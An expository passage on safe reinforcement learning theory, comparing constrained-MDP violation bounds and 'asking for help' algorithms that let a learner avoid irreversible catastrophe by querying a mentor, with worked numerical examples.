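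The guarantee is weaker against an adversary. Only the signed sum is of order $\sqrt{T}$, and the learner can match only a fraction $\rho/(1+\rho)$ of the best reward, where $\rho$ is now the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraints in every episode and at every step. The constants are large even for random constraints. With 25 states, five actions and five steps, the 95% bound on the clipped sum drops below the largest possible total only after about 59 million episodes.

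Zuo, Wang and He keep the violation nearly constant, growing at most like a power of $\log T$. They tighten the limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks over time. Because slack in one episode can't cancel a violation in another, each episode's margin has to cover that episode's own error, so it can't shrink faster than the error does. If only the signed sum mattered, the margins would just need to offset the errors in total. The stricter requirement raises regret to order $T^{5/6}$, or about 0.1 per episode after a million episodes, ignoring constants.

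| Method | Regret | Clipped violation | Needs a policy with slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | no |
| Müller and colleagues | $T^{0.93}$ | $T^{0.93}$ | yes |
| Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | yes, by a known margin |
| *Beyond Slater's Condition*, random constraints | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | no |
| Zuo, Wang and He | $T^{5/6}$ | nearly constant | yes |

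All five methods clip the expected cost of a policy, which can hide actual violations, just as the clipped total of a mixed strategy can. The coin-tossing robot has a clipped sum of zero and the alternating robot has a clipped sum of 25, yet each slides into the work area about 50 times over 1,000 episodes. The limit of 0.05 already allows some accidents, and the violation bound allows more on top of those.

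### Counting every step

In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) apply the limit to each step instead of the whole episode. Taking action $a_h$ in state $s_h$ at step $h$ adds $[c_h(s_h,a_h) - \tau]_+$ to the violation, where $c_h$ is the average cost of that action and $\tau$ is the limit. A step below the limit can no longer offset one above it. With $\tau = 0.5$, each slide into the work area adds 0.5, so both robots now have a total violation of about 25.

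An action is safe only if its own cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to also has a safe action. One finds the safe actions by working backwards from the last step. Every action in the work area costs 1, so that state has no safe action. The ramp is therefore unsafe even though its own cost is zero, and the robot has to use the corridor.

The learner does not initially know which actions are safe, so it tries every action it has not yet ruled out from the data. Its total violation is at most of order $H\sqrt{SAT} + S^2AH^2$, up to logarithmic factors. If every action that breaks the limit does so by at least some fixed amount, the total grows only like a power of $\log T$. The only feasibility assumption is that some safe policy exists from the starting state.

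These results cover mistakes that lead to worse states within an episode, but under the assumption that every new episode undoes the damage. The robot starts each delivery intact at the dock, however the last one ended. This assumption excludes permanent damage, which is the most important part of the problem for a vehicle that can crash only once.

### Maximizing the chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the sum over rounds with a product. In round $t$ the learner sees an input $x_t$ that describes its situation, and picks an action $y_t$. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole game is then

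$$\prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

For the probability of survival to approach one as the horizon $T$ grows, the total risk must tend to zero, so a sublinear total is not enough. Suppose the risk is $1/\sqrt{T}$ in every round, so the total risk is $\sqrt{T}$ and the average tends to zero. Over 10,000 rounds, the risk is 1% per round, and the chance of survival is $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$.

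The learner never observes $\mu_t$, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns from a mentor with a fixed policy $\pi^m$. In any round it may ask what the mentor would do, and then does that. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t\big(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^T \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

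Plaut, Zhu and Russell want both the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question to tend to zero. A learner that always asks has no regret but never becomes independent.

To know when to ask, the learner has to be able to transfer advice between similar situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that for some constant $L$ and any inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x - x'\| .$$

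If the learner does in situation $x$ what the mentor would do in $x'$, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

### Why similarity is not enough

Theorem 4.1 of the same paper shows that the worst-case expected regret tends to 1 for any algorithm that asks a sublinear number of questions. In this worst case, the learner almost certainly does not survive, even though the mentor certainly does.

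The proof uses two actions and random inputs between 0 and 1. It divides this interval into equal sections, and a coin toss decides which action is right in each. The right action has no risk, while the wrong action's risk rises from zero at the edges of a section to $L/2$ times the section's width in the middle. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the coin tosses in different sections can be independent without breaking the similarity assumption. An answer from the mentor therefore helps only within its own section, and the learner has to guess in sections where the mentor has not answered.

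With a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the learner is wrong in about half of them. The average risk of a wrong action is only 0.000025, but these risks add up to about 11, so the chance of survival is roughly $e^{-11}$, or 1 in 60,000. For survival to be this unlikely, the number of sections has to be well above the number of questions and well below the number of rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would carry so little risk that the learner would survive with a probability of at least about 0.6.

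### When asking works

The positive result, Theorem 5.2, also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One version requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The other requires a finite VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. This second version also requires that no small region of inputs be much more likely than under a uniform distribution.

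The algorithm asks the mentor for help in two cases. It runs Hedge over a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and asks at random in a small share of rounds to keep Hedge's weights up to date. In the other rounds, Hedge proposes an action. The algorithm then finds the nearest earlier input at which it asked about an unfamiliar situation and the mentor chose that same action. If that input is too far away, the algorithm asks the mentor. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

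Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the risk of each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner with one-dimensional inputs makes about 100 mistakes in a million rounds, each with an added risk of 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. The number of mistakes still grows with the horizon, as with a sublinear violation bound, but the added risk of each shrinks faster. In general, for inputs with $n$ coordinates, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, up to logarithms. Theorem 5.3 gives the same rate for the sum of the added risks as for regret.

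The algorithm would make about 100,000 queries in this example. With ten coordinates, it would make queries in about 72% of a million rounds, and the regret bound would reach 0.01 only after $10^{42}$ rounds.

The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a learner that matches a mentor with a 5% chance of disaster has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it. The similarity assumption is essential. If any departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the learner would have to avoid every mistake, and they show that this cannot be guaranteed even for a class with finite VC dimension and spread-out inputs.

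### No resets

A learner that is allowed to do nothing can easily avoid catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore also require high reward. Their setting is a Markov decision process with one long run and no resets, in which some actions may lead to states from which the learner cannot return.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to a state with high reward forever and the other to a state with low reward forever, and the learner has no way to tell which is which. It therefore can't safely try an untried action or ignore it. Some earlier work avoids the problem by comparing the learner with a good policy that starts from wherever the learner has ended up. A learner in Hell does perfectly by that standard, since no policy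 could do better there. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the learner with a mentor that runs separately from the same starting point. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the learner reaches Hell, regret is $T-1$.

The algorithm works much as before. It now assumes that copying the mentor's action from a similar state changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. Up to logarithms, Theorem 10 bounds both regret and the number of questions by order

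$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} .$$

The proof splits the regret into a part from reaching worse states than the mentor and a part from taking worse actions in the states the learner reaches. The first part is at most $T$ times the total added risk of the earlier model, because a catastrophe can at most eliminate all later reward. The added risk is of order $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, so the product is sublinear in $T$.

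Sublinear regret is therefore a much stronger guarantee here than in the standard game. With a one-dimensional state and a million steps, the bound on average regret is about 0.03 per step, ignoring constants. An early fall into Hell adds nearly 1 per step to regret, so if the mentor always reaches Heaven, the probability of such a fall can be at most about 3%. With a ten-dimensional state, the bound is about 0.53, which only limits that probability to about 53%.

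Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. It has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. It also has to observe the full state and know the class of policies that contains the mentor's. Starting with a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions.

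Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) test a more practical way for a robot to ask for help. *When to Ask for Help* studies robots that get stuck, for example after an arm pushes an object off a table. The algorithm learns to detect and avoid such states, and calls for help when the robot enters one. On a set of control tasks, it needed less training data and fewer interventions than existing methods. The states are irreversible only for the robot, since a person can put the object back on the table. Each failure requires one intervention, so it makes sense to add the failures up. A glass object may break when it falls, so the robot has to ask for help before pushing it.
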